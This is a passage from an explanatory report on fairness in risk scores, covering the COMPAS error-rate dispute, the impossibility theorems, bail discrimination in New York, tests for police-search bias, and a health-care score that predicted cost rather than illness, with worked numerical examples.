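|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had selected those people correctly. The false negative rates barely changed, because the extra reoffenders had scores similar to the others'. ProPublica's main finding therefore still held.

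The positive predictive values fell, and the difference between the races grew from 4 points to 6. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had both missed the error, so they had overstated how often flagged defendants reoffended. The correction does not support the claim that COMPAS exaggerated Black defendants' risk, since flagged Black defendants still reoffended more often than flagged white ones.

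### Why the error rates differed

Chouldechova showed that equal predictive values and unequal base rates lead to the kind of gap that ProPublica found. She derived this from an identity that connects the four measures in the tables above.

Suppose a group has *N* members and a base rate of *p*, so *N* · *p* of them reoffend. The score correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of these, where FNR is the false negative rate. Writing PPV for the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. The number of wrong flags is therefore *N* · *p* · (1 − FNR) · (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the number of people who do not reoffend, *N* · (1 − *p*), gives the false positive rate:

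FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

Now take two groups with the same positive predictive value, 60 per cent, and the same false negative rate, 35 per cent, but different base rates:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correct flags (65% of reoffenders) | 325 | 260 |
| Wrong flags (two for every three correct ones) | 217 | 173 |
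| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but the false positive rate is 14 points higher in the group with the higher base rate. That group has more correct flags and, because reliability is equal, proportionally more wrong ones. It also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so the wrong flags affect a larger share of them.

Putting ProPublica's published figures into the identity gives:

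| | *p*/(1 − *p*) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 45% |
| White | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 23% |
| Black ÷ white | 1.63 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.91 |

The difference in base rates alone multiplies the false positive rate by 1.63. With their own base rate but white defendants' values for the other two factors, Black defendants would have had a false positive rate of 38 per cent. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for about 15 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates.

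The identity is only arithmetic, so it doesn't show why any of the factors differ. Black defendants' lower false negative rate could come from higher risk or from unfairly inflated scores. Inflated scores would normally make flags less reliable for Black defendants, but in these data the flags were slightly more reliable for them.

### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova's theorem concerns a yes-or-no flag that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If the flag has the same positive predictive value in two groups with different base rates, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. This follows from the identity, because when the positive predictive value and false negative rate are equal across groups, the false positive rate is proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*). The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the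 flag is never wrong, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It covers scores that are probabilities and does not need a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
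3. People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information predicts every outcome perfectly.

One way to see this is to write *x* for the average score of people without the outcome and *y* for the average score of people with it. Under the second and third conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so in each group

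*p* = (1 − *p*) · *x* + *p* · *y*

and therefore *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The only way out is for *y* to be 1, which would mean dividing by zero. The first equation then forces *x* to be 0, and a score that gives 1 to everyone with the outcome and 0 to everyone else is a perfect prediction.

The scores in the loan table near the start of this report are calibrated and the base rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the scores must violate at least one of the other two conditions, and they violate both. People who repay have an average score of 33 per cent in group A and 26 per cent in group B. People who default have an average score of 50 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B.

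Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so allowing small differences does not remove the conflict. The theorems apply to human judgment as much as to software. When base rates are equal, some score can meet all three conditions, but a particular score may not. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would meet them, but it would be useless for deciding whom to release.

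Researchers disagree about how troubling these results are. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) describes hard trade-offs between kinds of fairness, and between fairness and accuracy. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the theorems mainly show that flawed criteria conflict with each other. They consider the criteria flawed because an error rate is a poor guide to whether a decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard.

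### Two distributions of risk and one threshold

The reason is infra-marginality, which can make error rates differ even between groups with equal base rates. Suppose a court knows everyone's true risk of reoffending and detains anybody whose risk is 40 per cent or more. It applies this threshold to two groups of 1,000 people. In one group the risks are widely spread, and in the other they are bunched around the average:

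| | Spread-out group | Bunched group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk | 250 | 50 |
| 30% risk | 500 | 900 |
| 50% risk, detained | 250 | 50 |
| Base rate | 30% | 30% |
| Detained, would not have reoffended | 125 | 25 |
| False positive rate | 18% | 4% |

The groups have the same base rate, and the court applies the same rule to everyone, but the false positive rate is five times as high in the spread-out group because more of its members are above the threshold.

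A group can have a higher base rate than another group and still have a lower false positive rate. If everyone in the bunched group had a 35 per cent risk, its base rate would rise to 35 per cent and its false positive rate would fall to zero.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated each defendant's risk of violent reoffending from the Broward County records, without using race. A single threshold that detained the riskiest 30 per cent of defendants would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white ones. These false positive rates differ by a larger factor than those ProPublica reported for COMPAS, although the threshold is the same for everyone. Black defendants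 more often had high estimated risks, partly because they were more likely to have been arrested before.

### The price of equal false positive rates

A court that wants equal false positive rates can use different thresholds for different groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues start with a simple model in which preventing a violent crime has a benefit of 1 and detaining someone has a harm of *c*, a number between 0 and 1. The expected gain from detaining a person is their risk minus *c*, so the court does best by detaining everyone whose risk is above *c*.

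If the court must also equalise false positive rates, the best rule still uses risk thresholds, but they generally differ by group. For example, the court might detain white defendants whose risk is at least 10 per cent and Black defendants whose risk is at least 20 per cent. It would then detain a white defendant with a 15 per cent risk but release a Black defendant with the same risk.

To estimate the cost, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 defendants. They kept the share detained at 30 per cent and looked for the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime while meeting each of three requirements. They compared the results with those of a single threshold:

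| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of earlier convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means the person would go free under the single threshold. Crime rises because the number of detainees is fixed, so each low-risk person in jail takes the place of a higher-risk person. The increase is relative to the violent crime that released defendants commit under the single threshold.

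The estimates cover only immediate effects and depend on several choices. A county could instead detain fewer people, or spend money on services that help released defendants stay out of trouble. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also included people in their data if they had either spent two years free without a violent arrest or had such an arrest within two years. Barenstein criticised this kind of either-or rule, and it probably makes their base rates too high, though it is unclear how much this affects the percentages. The method also cannot show what defendants who were never released would have done.

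Chouldechova considers which measures a designer could allow to differ between Black and white defendants. Keeping the positive predictive value equal while lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to the white level would raise their false negative rate from 28 per cent to about 70, so the score would miss most Black reoffenders. She prefers, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ. If Black defendants had the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants, the identity implies that their positive predictive value would be about 70 per cent, against 59 per cent for white defendants, so a flag would be stronger evidence that a Black defendant would reoffend than that a white one would.

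A court could also limit the difference in false positive rates, for example to 5 percentage points, instead of eliminating it, and the result about thresholds would still hold. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the *Pareto frontier* of such compromises, which consists of the decision rules that no other rule can beat on safety or equality without doing worse on the other. A court can use the frontier to see how much safety it gives up for each step towards equality, but it has to decide on other grounds whether equal false positive rates are worth having.

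### Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair

The philosopher Robert Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates do not matter in themselves. Any decision under uncertainty exposes people to possible mistakes, and for Long a procedure is fair if the threshold at which it acts gives proper weight to the interests of everyone exposed to them. Calibration matters because the same score must mean the same risk for everybody. Equalizing false positive rates would generally mean treating people with the same risk differently.

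Long illustrates this with a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers know only the length of each person's stride, which predicts height equally well for men and women, and they exclude everyone with a long stride. Of the people short enough for the trip, they exclude 20 of the 100 women and 40 of the 80 men. The false positive rate is therefore 20 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men, even though stride length does not exaggerate men's height. To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while accepting men with the same stride.

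(Long says that the group with the higher base rate will always have the higher false positive rate. The bunched group with a 35 per cent risk is a counterexample, but his argument needs only the usual case.)

His other example uses COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of another arrest. A false positive is then someone who receives money but is not in the intended group. Equalising false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, making it harder for them to get the money. Equalising false negative rates would also favour white defendants, because they have the higher rate, even though the false negative is arguably the harmful mistake here, since it denies money to someone who should have had it. People who support equal error rates to help a disadvantaged group therefore need a further reason, since equalising the rates does not always help that group.

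The case for caring about false positives starts with their effect on defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that members of the higher-scoring group who do not reoffend have done nothing to deserve their higher scores. In Broward County, 45 of every 100 Black defendants who did not reoffend were flagged, compared with 23 of every 100 white defendants who did not reoffend. Long can answer that nobody could have told these people apart from others with the same risk. That is a good defence of the person who set the threshold, but it does not reduce the burden on the defendants.

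Chouldechova measures this burden by supposing that a court gives one penalty to people with a flag and a lighter one to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the races in average penalty is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag meant 12 months in jail and no flag meant none, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants among those who did not reoffend, and 2.4 months more among those who did.

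She also applied a simplified version of Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines to the Broward data. Black defendants received longer hypothetical sentences than white defendants with the same outcome at every level of charge except the most serious, for which there were few cases. The gap in false positive rates also remained among people with few earlier offences. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the unadjusted odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and charge reduced this ratio to 1.7. Like ProPublica's model, hers leaves out most of the questionnaire, so the remaining gap is not good evidence that COMPAS treated equal risks differently. It does show that, even among people with similar records, Black defendants who did not reoffend were flagged more often than white defendants who did not.

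Long's argument against using false positive rates as a test of bias is convincing, but it does not settle how harshly a court should treat people on the basis of a risk score. Chouldechova's calculation suggests that courts could reduce the unequal burden without separate thresholds by reducing the difference between the penalties. If supervision at home replaced jail, each false positive would do less harm, and the gap in burden between the races would shrink in proportion.

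### What calibration can miss

The dispute established that unequal error rates alone do not show bias. A score can also be calibrated and still be biased, as in the earlier example of a bank that scored people only by neighbourhood.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a dishonest official who wants to release every white defendant. The official announces that everyone with a risk above 30 per cent will stay in jail. The base rate is 20 per cent for both Black and white defendants. The official uses criminal records to divide Black defendants into people with risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20 per cent.

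Suppose there are 1,000 defendants of each race, and 200 in each group have a true risk of 40 per cent. The official detains 200 Black defendants and no white ones. The scores are perfectly calibrated, because 20 per cent of the people with a score of 20 reoffend in both groups. But a Black and a white defendant with the same 40 per cent risk get different scores, which is bias as this report defines it. An auditor cannot detect this bias from scores and outcomes alone, and would also need the information that the official ignored.

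The same thing can happen without dishonesty if a score relies on facts that separate high-risk from low-risk people well in one group and badly in another. The evidence on whether this happened with COMPAS is limited. Corbett-Davies and colleagues fitted a new model to all the information in their data except race. Given one person who committed a violent crime and one who did not, the model gave the first the higher risk 75 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve the model. This is mildly reassuring, but the data contained only a few facts about each person.

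COMPAS was roughly calibrated for race in the county, but it was badly calibrated for gender there, as the earlier comparison of women and men with a score of seven showed.

Calibration's other weakness is that it depends on the recorded outcome. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is limited to new arrests. Suppose that, among people with the same score, 50 per cent of Black defendants and 75 per cent of white defendants commit another crime. If police arrest 60 per cent of the Black offenders and 40 per cent of the white ones, the arrest rate is 30 per cent for both groups. The score looks calibrated, although the white defendants are more likely to commit another crime. ProPublica's measures have the same problem, because some of its false positives may be people who committed crimes that police never solved.

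Arrests for violence are probably a better record of conduct than arrests for minor drug offences. In the data that Flores and colleagues used, 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Race no longer predicted such an arrest once they took age, gender and the COMPAS score into account. This makes it less likely that the policing of minor crime explains the whole result. But Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. An auditor could not tell whether COMPAS was calibrated for crime as well as for arrest without knowing how the unsolved crimes were divided between Black and white defendants.

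## Bail decisions in New York City

A judge can release one group more often than another while treating people with the same future conduct alike. Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants are awaiting trial, and 20 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second would offend if released. In both groups, the judge releases 90 per cent of those who would not offend and 50 per cent of those who would.

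| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would not offend | 800 | 600 |
| – released | 720 | 540 |
| Would offend | 200 | 400 |
| – released | 100 | 200 |
| Release rate | 82% | 74% |

The raw gap is 8 points and the conditional gap is zero. An auditor could see this if they knew what every defendant would have done if released, but court records include outcomes only for the people the judge released, because someone in jail cannot skip a court date or commit a burglary. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels problem*. Among the people released, 12 per cent of the first group and 27 per cent of the second offend. Both figures are well below the true base rates because the judge has kept many of the likely offenders in jail.

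The economists Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found a way around the problem for New York City in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. Defendants there see a bail judge soon after arrest, usually for a few minutes. The judge can release them without conditions or set bail, and those who cannot pay it stay in jail. Under the law, judges are supposed to release most defendants while limiting *pretrial misconduct*, which the study defines as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends.

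The city held 1,458,056 of these hearings between November 2008 and November 2013. Arnold and colleagues kept 595,186 cases before 268 judges, mainly by dropping cases that ended at the hearing or were heading for dismissal. Judges released 76.7 per cent of white defendants and 69.5 per cent of Black defendants, a raw gap of 7.2 percentage points. The gap was 6.8 points between defendants who came before the same court in the same period, and this is the gap the researchers try to explain.

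### The two missing numbers

The auditor in the example above knows that the judge released 720 people from the first group who did not offend and 100 who did. To turn these counts into release rates, the auditor needs to know how many people of each kind there were to begin with, which follows from the group's average risk. Writing μ for that average:

release rate of people who would not offend = share of the group released without offending / (1 − μ)

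release rate of people who would offend = share of the group released and offending / μ

For the second group, the first rate is 54/60, or 90 per cent, and the second rate is 20/40, or 50 per cent. The auditor needs only one average for each group, not the risk of each individual.

Arnold and colleagues combine the two rates by reweighting the people released so that both groups have the same mix of would-be offenders and others. In the example, 30 per cent of people across both groups would offend. The 720 non-offenders released from the first group count as 720 × 70/80 = 630, and the 100 offenders count as 100 × 30/20 = 150. In the second group, the 540 non-offenders count as 540 × 70/60 = 630, and the 200 offenders count as 200 × 30/40 = 150. The reweighted release rate is 78 per cent in both groups, so the 8-point gap disappears.

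### What the lenient judges reveal

The remaining problem is to estimate each group's average risk, which is possible because of how New York schedules its judges. Judges rotate through courtroom shifts, and police and lawyers can hardly predict who will preside over a case. Judges who work in the same court at the same time therefore see roughly the same mix of defendants. The researchers checked this and found that a judge's leniency was almost unrelated to the defendants' age, record and charges.

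If one of these judges released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the average risk. No judge does, but some come close. For example, if judges who release 70, 80 and 90 per cent of a group see misconduct in 26, 29 and 32 per cent of the people they release, extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives an average risk of 35 per cent.

Arnold and colleagues did this separately for white and Black defendants, using three kinds of curve. The "local" line gives the most weight to the most lenient judges.

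| Curve | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black | Conditional gap (points) | Share of the 6.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 | 79% |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 | 79% |
| Local line | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 | 62% |

The study's main result is its lowest estimate, so at least 62 per cent of the gap in release rates remained between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Differences in risk explained the rest. Closing this remaining gap would have meant releasing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year, or detaining as many more white defendants.

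Among defendants who would not have committed misconduct (missing court or getting arrested), judges released 86 per cent of white defendants and 83 per cent of Black defendants. Among those who would have, they released 59 and 52 per cent. About two-thirds of the 4.2-point conditional gap thus comes from greater leniency towards white defendants who would have committed misconduct, though this split is less certain than the total. For anyone mainly concerned about jailing people who would not have committed misconduct, the relevant gap is between 2 and 3 points.

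### How much depends on the curve

The obvious weakness of this method is that it extrapolates to a release rate of 100 per cent, where no data exist. Arnold and colleagues tested their curves on something they could observe for every defendant, the misconduct predicted from the defendant's record and charges. Extrapolating from the released defendants came close to the true average for both races. They also calculated that, with white defendants' average risk at 34.6 per cent, the conditional gap would vanish only if Black defendants' average risk were 51.6 per cent, a difference of 17 points instead of the estimated 9.

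*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) bounds a group's average risk of misconduct without using a curve. If a judge releases 90 per cent of a group and 30 per cent of those released commit misconduct, then 27 per cent of the whole group were released and committed misconduct. The other 10 per cent stayed in jail, and anywhere from none to all of them might have committed misconduct if released, so the average risk must be between 27 and 37 per cent. Each judge's decisions give such a range, and because the judges see comparable defendants, the true average must lie within all of the ranges.

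This reasoning puts the conditional gap in the New York data between 4.0 and 8.2 points. The main estimate of 4.2 is near the bottom of that range, so it looks cautious. The top of the range is higher than the raw gap and could be right only if white defendants were the riskier group. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to between 1.0 and 9.6 points, which still excludes zero.

The result also depends on what counts as misconduct. If police are quicker to arrest Black people who commit a new crime, the records overstate Black defendants' risk and the method understates the conditional gap. Missed court dates are less affected by this problem, and counting only those gave a similar result. New York law told judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates. The main analysis counts Hispanic defendants as white or Black. Comparing non-Hispanic white defendants with Black and Hispanic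 defendants together raised the conditional gap to 11.2 points.

Arnold and colleagues estimate that 87 per cent of judges had a conditional gap in favour of white defendants. The judges with the largest raw gaps were mostly those with the largest conditional gaps, so an auditor could use raw gaps to decide which judges to look at first. Raw gaps would be a poor target, however, because in a simulation, making every judge release both races at the same rate left white defendants nearly 2 percentage points less likely to go free than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

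### The same test for an algorithm

The companion paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applies the method to software that recommends whom to release. The researchers trained a model on the charges and criminal history of released defendants, and set its threshold so that it would release 73 per cent of people, as the judges did. To test the model, an auditor must also estimate, for each race, how often it would recommend release for people who would commit misconduct if released, including those whom judges detained. The researchers extrapolated this rate from the lenient judges too.

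| | Raw gap (points) | Conditional gap (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.8 | 4.2 | 62% |
| Machine-learning model | 10.4 | 7.9 | 76% |
| Simpler model | 9.1 | 6.7 | 74% |

Both models had larger gaps than the judges, before and after conditioning. But the paper's estimates imply that, among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the machine-learning model would release about 85 per cent of white defendants and 83 per cent of Black defendants, almost the same as the judges. Among those who would commit misconduct, it would release 65 per cent of white defendants and 49 per cent of Black defendants, and only this difference was statistically clear. The model was better at spotting future misconduct among Black defendants. This counts as a disadvantage to them under the method, because a larger share of them stay in jail than of white defendants who would behave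 the same way.

Missing outcomes affected the result less here than one might expect. An auditor who looked only at released defendants would have found a conditional gap 1.2 points smaller.

### Hit rates and thresholds

An older way to deal with missing outcomes is to look only at cases with known outcomes. The economist Gary Becker proposed this *outcome test* for bank loans, and researchers have often applied it to police searches. If officers find drugs or weapons on a smaller share of the Black drivers they search than of the white drivers, researchers using the test conclude that the officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

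Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how infra-marginality can make an outcome test misleading. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance, and officers can tell the types apart. If officers search everyone whose chance is above 10 per cent, their hit rate will be 75 per cent for white drivers and 50 per cent for Black drivers, even though they apply the same threshold to both groups.

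*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) notes that the outcome test can also miss discrimination. For example, officers might search white drivers only when the chance of finding contraband is above 40 per cent, but search Black drivers when it is above 10 per cent. If the white drivers they search all have a 50 per cent chance of carrying contraband, while half of the Black drivers they search have a 20 per cent chance and half have an 80 per cent chance, the hit rate is 50 per cent for both groups despite the different thresholds.

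Adding the search rate does not always help. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which every visible figure is the same but the discrimination runs in opposite directions:

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share searched | 71% | 64% |
| Hit rate | 39% | 44% |
| Search threshold, first situation | 30% | 35% |
| Search threshold, second situation | 30% | 25% |

In the first situation, officers search red drivers on less evidence. In the second, they search blue drivers on less evidence. But blue drivers' risks are more spread out, so officers can rule out more of them and are more often right about the ones they search.

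Simoiu and colleagues therefore developed the *threshold test*, which estimates the thresholds directly. It assumes that every stopped driver has some probability of carrying contraband, and that officers search when this probability exceeds a threshold, which can differ by race and police department. For each race in each department, the probabilities follow a curve with its own average and spread. That leaves too many unknowns, so the test also assumes that the average and the spread each combine one effect of race and one of department. A computer then looks for thresholds and curves that reproduce the observed search and hit rates.

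An analysis of 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina, using the threshold test, showed that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. By 2017, researchers had used the threshold test on tens of millions of stops across the United States, according to *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017). The test's main weakness is that its results depend partly on the assumed curves, as Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2018). *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) offers an alternative that is easier to carry out and gives correct answers under a weaker assumption about the distributions of risk. This alternative is sometimes inconclusive, and it can detect discrimination but not measure how much there is.

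### The same outcome or the same risk

Even with perfect data, the New York method and the threshold test could disagree, because they measure discrimination differently. Simoiu and colleagues say that officers discriminate if they search one group at a lower risk than another. Arnold and colleagues look for differences in release rates between groups among people who would go on to behave the same way, regardless of what the judge could have known about them at the time.

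The judge from the start of this section can pass both tests. Suppose that the judge sees a report on each defendant, favourable or unfavourable, and releases everyone whose report is favourable. The earlier figures then give the risk in each category:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable report | 820 | 740 |
| – would offend | 12% | 27% |
| Unfavourable report | 180 | 260 |
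| – would offend | 56% | 77% |

This judge might be releasing everyone whose risk is below 40 per cent. A more lenient judge who sets the threshold at 60 per cent also applies one standard to everyone, but would release the whole first group and only those people in the second group who have favourable reports.

| Released by the lenient judge | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who would not offend | 100% | 90% |
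| People who would offend | 100% | 50% |

The lenient judge passes the test of equal risk but fails the test of equal outcomes. The gap between the two demographic groups is 10 points among people who would not offend and 50 points among those who would. The judge practises statistical discrimination by using a group's base rate to interpret a report, so someone with an unfavourable report goes free in the first group and to jail in the second. Ignoring group membership would solve the problem here, but the New York algorithm never used race and still had the problem.

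Comparing people of equal risk is the right way to tell whether a judge or an officer applied one standard to the evidence. Defenders of this comparison can add that an outcome is partly luck. In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) adapted Becker's test to audit recommendations on the networking site LinkedIn. They observe that a better-qualified candidate can still end up with a worse result, and they define "equally qualified" by the results a candidate is likely to get rather than by a single result.

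Comparing people with the same outcome shows how a system of decisions and evidence affects people who would behave alike. It can detect harm that remains even when judges treat equal risks equally. If past policing has given Black defendants longer criminal records than white defendants who behave the same way, a judge who relies on those records can jail a larger share of Black than white defendants among those who would have caused no trouble. As in the COMPAS dispute, though, such a gap does not prove that the judge did anything wrong.

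US law calls an unjustified difference in a policy's effects *disparate impact*, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. Arnold and colleagues present their comparison by outcome as a measure of it, and Jung and colleagues do the same with their comparison by risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's 2020 working paper on New York, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attributes about two-thirds of the gap to "racial discrimination", while the version published in 2022 attributes it to disparate impact. The later wording is safer, because a reader could easily take "racial discrimination" to mean that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard.

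To find out whether they did, the researchers fitted a model of how judges weigh evidence and estimated that 65 per cent of white defendants and 58 per cent of Black defendants on the borderline of release would commit misconduct. Judges therefore seem to have held Black defendants to a lower limit on risk when deciding whether to release them, though the difference is only on the edge of statistical significance.

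Arnold and colleagues also used the model to simulate judges who relaxed their threshold for Black defendants to match the one for white defendants. The Black release rate rose from 70 to 80 per cent, and the gap between people with the same outcome reversed, from 4.7 points in favour of white defendants to 4.2 points in favour of Black defendants. It reversed because judges in the model have less precise evidence about Black defendants and so rely more on the group's average risk, which is low enough for release. Tightening the threshold for white defendants instead left almost no gap between people with the same outcome. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they show that the two tests can give opposite results for real courts as well as invented ones.

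Comparing defendants at equal risk can also reveal a problem that raw figures don't show. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) analysed 89,751 cases from two Pennsylvania counties and modelled the decisions of the 50 busiest magistrates. Black and white defendants had to pay bail at fairly similar rates. But nearly all 50 magistrates were more willing to demand cash bail from Black defendants than from white defendants with the same estimated risk of skipping trial.

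### Too few controls or too many

Many studies of discrimination use a simpler approach. They compare people who match on everything in the records, such as age, charge and criminal history. Jung and colleagues describe two ways this can fail.

If loan officers look at payment history and the auditor's data do not include it, a difference in payment history between groups will look like discrimination. This is *omitted-variable bias*. Auditors usually respond by adding more variables, but they can also control for too much. In the 1950s the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black workers. The US Supreme Court later ruled that the requirement was illegal because it had little to do with job performance. A study that compared only workers with the same education would have found a smaller racial gap in promotions, since it would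 have treated the unjustified requirement as a legitimate reason. Jung and colleagues call this *included-variable bias*.

Both errors appear in the New York bail data. Controlling for defendants' characteristics and charges reduces the raw gap from 6.8 to 5.2 points. This is still above the main estimate of 4.2 because the controls miss part of the difference in risk. Adding the same controls to the reweighted comparison lowers the gap from 4.2 to 3.5 points. This removes 0.7 points of disparity that arises through things like criminal history and that the potential for misconduct can't justify.

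Jung and colleagues propose to use every available variable, but only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. Their *risk-adjusted regression* has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk from everything in the records, including race if it improves the prediction.
2. Compare decisions between groups while holding only this risk constant.
3. Calculate how much the result would change if the decision-maker had relevant information that the records lack.

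In the power company example, a diploma that did not predict good work would hardly affect the estimates in the first step, so it could not hide the gap in the second.

Applied to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011, the method showed that officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same estimated chance of carrying one. The gaps were considerably larger than those from a standard regression that controlled for all the variables, so the regression understated the disparity in this case, although it looked more thorough.

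The method still has the problem of missing outcomes, because police learn whether someone has a weapon only if they search them. The risk estimates for everyone else assume that people who look alike in the data are equally likely to have a weapon, and the third step can only show how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the result. The bail study did not need this assumption because defendants were assigned to judges at random.

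## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness

Conditioning on an outcome can hide a bias if the outcome is a poor measure of what matters. The best-known example is a commercial score that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The score still looked fair by the standard that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

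Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied the score at a large academic hospital. The hospital ran a care management programme that gave patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Such programmes are expensive, so health systems try to give the places to the patients who will benefit most. They assume these are the patients with the greatest needs, and they use software to predict who they will be. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million Americans a year.

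The software predicted each patient's total medical spending in the next year from their insurance claims in the previous year. It used age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

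The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average spending in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Spending differed by only 3 or 4 per cent between Black and white patients with the same score, so the score was close to calibrated for cost. But at the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients. Medical tests also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. According to earlier research that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, the difference in blood sugar alone implies a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

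The score gave Black patients fewer places than their poorer health warranted, but the raw figures would not have alarmed an auditor checking whether Black patients were being left out. Black patients made up 12 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those above the 97th percentile, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify automatically. However, they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for white patients.

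To estimate how many more Black patients the programme would have selected without the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score, the researchers simulated closing it. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

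### A perfect prediction of the wrong outcome

An accurate model can produce this result. Suppose a hospital has 100 white and 100 Black patients, with illness distributed identically in the two groups. Each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient but only $1,500 for a Black patient, who finds it harder to get care. A model predicts each patient's spending perfectly, and the hospital accepts anyone with predicted spending of at least $8,000.

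| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Spending, white | Spending, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | 25 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | 25 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 6 | 25 | $12,000 | $9,000 |

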